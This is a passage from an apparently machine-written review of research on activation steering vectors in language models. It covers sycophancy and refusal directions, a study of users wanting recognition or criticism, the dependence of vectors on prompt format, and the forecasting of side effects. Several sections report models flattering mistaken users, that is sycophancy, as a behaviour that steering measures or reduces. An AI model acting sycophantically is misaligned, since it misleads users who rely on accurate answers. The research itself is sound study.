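| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. The hallucination vector increased hallucination whether it was added or subtracted, as a general disturbance might. But on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, it worked as intended in seven of eight combinations of model and sign. The vector may therefore affect which supplied answer the model chooses without controlling whether the model makes things up.

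The limits on side effects also protected only what Raj measured. At the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 operating points kept both their behavioural effect and their general test scores on new questions. At the 1-point limit, only 9 of 24 did. Raj had not used GSM8K to choose the settings, and accuracy on it fell by an average of 10 percentage points even with the 3-point limit. That estimate is rough because it uses only 64 questions, and the fall was clear in only 14 of 56 conditions.

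### Recognition or criticism

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tried to rule out more specific explanations using 120 messages in which someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The opening clause conveys which they want, and the rest of the message is the same either way. A classifier at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B identified the wish perfectly, even in wordings it had not seen, while a classifier using only the words was right 48% of the time. The model still offered feedback in 35% of its replies to users who wanted recognition.

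Adding the difference of means at layer 24 did not fix this, and strengthening it tended to produce more feedback. Adding the classifier's weights at layer 30 raised the share of replies without feedback from 65% to 98%. Kwon acknowledges that the method and the layer changed together. In a later test in the same study, steering at layer 24 left the share at 67%, which suggests that the layer mattered. That test apparently used the classifier's weights, which the appendix gives as the standard direction. Without a test of the difference of means at layer 30, these results don't show that a classifier gives a better direction.

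A direction that accurately detects a concept can have the wrong sign for steering. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes such directions in attention heads. Adding one of them suppresses the concept, and subtracting it promotes the concept.

Kwon compared the successful direction with 48 random vectors of the same length on 24 messages, counting how many more replies contained feedback when steering towards criticism than towards recognition. The difference was 14 replies in Qwen2.5-3B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the most effective random vectors reached 13 and 15, so the learned direction passed by one reply in each model. The direction for a different pair of wishes, support or practical help, failed. Its differences were 6 and 11 in the two models tested, while random vectors reached 19 and 16. Kwon reports this as a null result. Beating random vectors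 is weak evidence that a direction represents the trait it is named after, but the comparison can still expose an effect that almost any disturbance would produce.

The direction might also be nothing more than a habit of withholding feedback, since the main measure counts any coherent reply without feedback as a success. To test this, Kwon added the same vector to messages that asked for criticism:

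| Model | Feedback when requested, unsteered | Feedback when requested, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | 77% and 80% | 7% and 12% |

When steered, Llama still gave much of the requested feedback, but the Qwen models gave almost none. Kwon interprets this as the steered wish for recognition overriding the request. A simple habit of withholding feedback would cause the same drop, so this test can't separate the two explanations.

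Kwon relies more on comparing directions. He fitted a second direction to whether the model's replies contained feedback, regardless of what the users wanted. Its cosine with the direction for the wish was between 0.09 and 0.13, compared with 0.01 to 0.09 for random vectors. The two directions are clearly different, but nearly perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect on behaviour, and Kwon describes the feedback direction as a noisy estimate. A better test would be to ask the steered model what the sender wanted, much as Zhao and colleagues asked about harm, because a vector that only suppresses feedback should not change the answer.

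Kwon had stronger evidence against the suggestion that the vector just promotes openings such as "Congratulations". In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was equally large after he removed the first sentence of every reply, so steering had changed the rest of the reply too. In Llama, removing the first sentence reduced the difference from 7 replies to 4. In Qwen2.5-3B, the effect mostly faded in longer replies, and removing the first sentence left no effect in the intended direction. For that model, Kwon's argument depends on a low cosine between the learned direction and the direction for opening words.

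### One behaviour in several prompt formats

A direction that passes these tests may still depend on how the researcher wrote the prompts. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats the source text and the token position as choices that help define a vector, although most researchers regard them as setup details.

Braun tested seven prompt formats on 36 behaviours. The formats combined up to three elements: an answer already in place, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. According to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors for the same behaviour had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on the pair of formats compared. Sampling error can't explain the low values, because vectors from different samples in one format had a cosine above 0.99.

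Suppose two vectors share a component for the behaviour, and each also has a component for its own format. If the format components are equally long and perpendicular to each other and to the shared component, each vector has a cosine of $\sqrt{c}$ with the shared component, where $c$ is the cosine between the two vectors. A $c$ of 0.07 gives 0.26, and a $c$ of 0.86 gives 0.93. Under these assumptions, two vectors for the same behaviour could both consist mostly of their format components. Averaging vectors from several formats would reduce those components.

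The average effects of the different formats often correlated above 0.8 across behaviours, but the correlations across individual questions varied much more, and some were negative. Two vectors with the same average score could therefore change the answers to different questions, so the average alone can't show whether they produce the same change.

How well a steering vector works also depends on the prompt format at test time. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built vectors from plain prompts and tested them after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for steering, which is often meant to produce behaviour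 the model doesn't normally show.

### Forecasting side effects

A direction with a specific effect should leave most unrelated traits unchanged, but a researcher can't measure every trait. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built difference-of-means directions from prompts that expressed or suppressed each behaviour. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 directions reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, and the researchers tested how each of these affected all the other behaviours.

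Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. The learned vectors therefore had much larger effects than random ones even on behaviours they weren't built to change, so having a larger effect on a behaviour than a random vector does not justify naming a vector after that behaviour.

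A single pattern, running mostly from terse replies to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects, so vectors for initiative, explanation and concision partly changed the same thing. Differences in response length explained at most 19% of the measured effects. But some of these effects may reflect how the researchers defined the behaviours, since a judge could give related scores to behaviours that overlap, and concise replies can hardly contain long explanations.

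Researchers sometimes use the cosine between two steering directions to predict side effects. The cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered, but the side effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Even the best version of the cosine explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Raj also found only a weak rank correlation, 0.29, between cosines and effects on other behaviours.

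Ong and colleagues instead forecast the effects from text the model writes without steering. They trained a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$ at a later layer, and fitted a linear map $W$ from activations at the steering layer to activations at that later layer. For a vector $v_i$ built to steer behaviour $i$, the forecast effect on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j .$$

The formula treats the steered and measured behaviours differently, so swapping them can reverse the predicted effect. Training took 1,288 to 2,039 responses per model, while measuring all the effects by steering took about 128,000. Among the 10% of effects with the largest forecasts, the method predicted the sign correctly 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

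The forecasts were less useful for finding the largest side effects. A behaviour's average sensitivity to other steering vectors predicted the size of an effect better, but estimating it requires steering the model. A researcher could use the forecasts to choose which traits to test, but a side effect that was not forecast could still be large. Low cosine similarity, which researchers sometimes treat as reassurance, is also an unreliable sign of safety, because similarity to a refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal.

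### Choosing tests for a contrast set

For outcome-labelled sets, the most useful tests depend on whether one answer could correct many failures. If it could, as in the contradiction task, Cross-Rule Transfer and a tuned logit bias matter most. Checking which output words a direction favours cannot replace them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures success by the probability of a particular target word, which a logit bias could also raise.

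If every problem has a different answer, a logit bias can't supply the solutions, and the more serious alternative explanation is often that the vector represents how easy a problem is. To test this, a researcher could build a second vector by contrasting easy and hard problems that the model solved, so that success doesn't differ between the groups. If that vector improves accuracy as much as the "reasoning" vector, the improvement is not good evidence of better reasoning.

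Researchers should test answer-labelled directions on questions where the model prefers the wrong answer. If the answers have letters, researchers should also reassign the letters and report the effect for each one. Tan and colleagues' results showed that balancing the letters in the contrast set isn't enough.

Another test reverses the user's belief. Luo and colleagues tested their direction against sycophancy on 64 facts, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right, using two models and two automatic scores. Steering favoured the correct answer in all four combinations of model and score when the user was wrong, but it favoured the wrong answer in three of them when the user was right. The direction may therefore have made the models oppose the user. But when people rated free-form replies from one of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering increased correct answers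 to mistaken users by 17 percentage points without reducing them for users who were right. The result of this test can therefore depend on how researchers measure the answers.

For concept-labelled sets, the most important test is comparison with a rival vector built in the same way, because matched pairs can't remove a property that changes with every edit. Testing the vector in an unrelated domain can then show whether its name is too narrow, as it did when directions built from photographs and computer code changed answers about beliefs. Building the vector in several prompt formats would also help. If the researcher filtered the pairs by outcome, the tests for outcome labels also apply.
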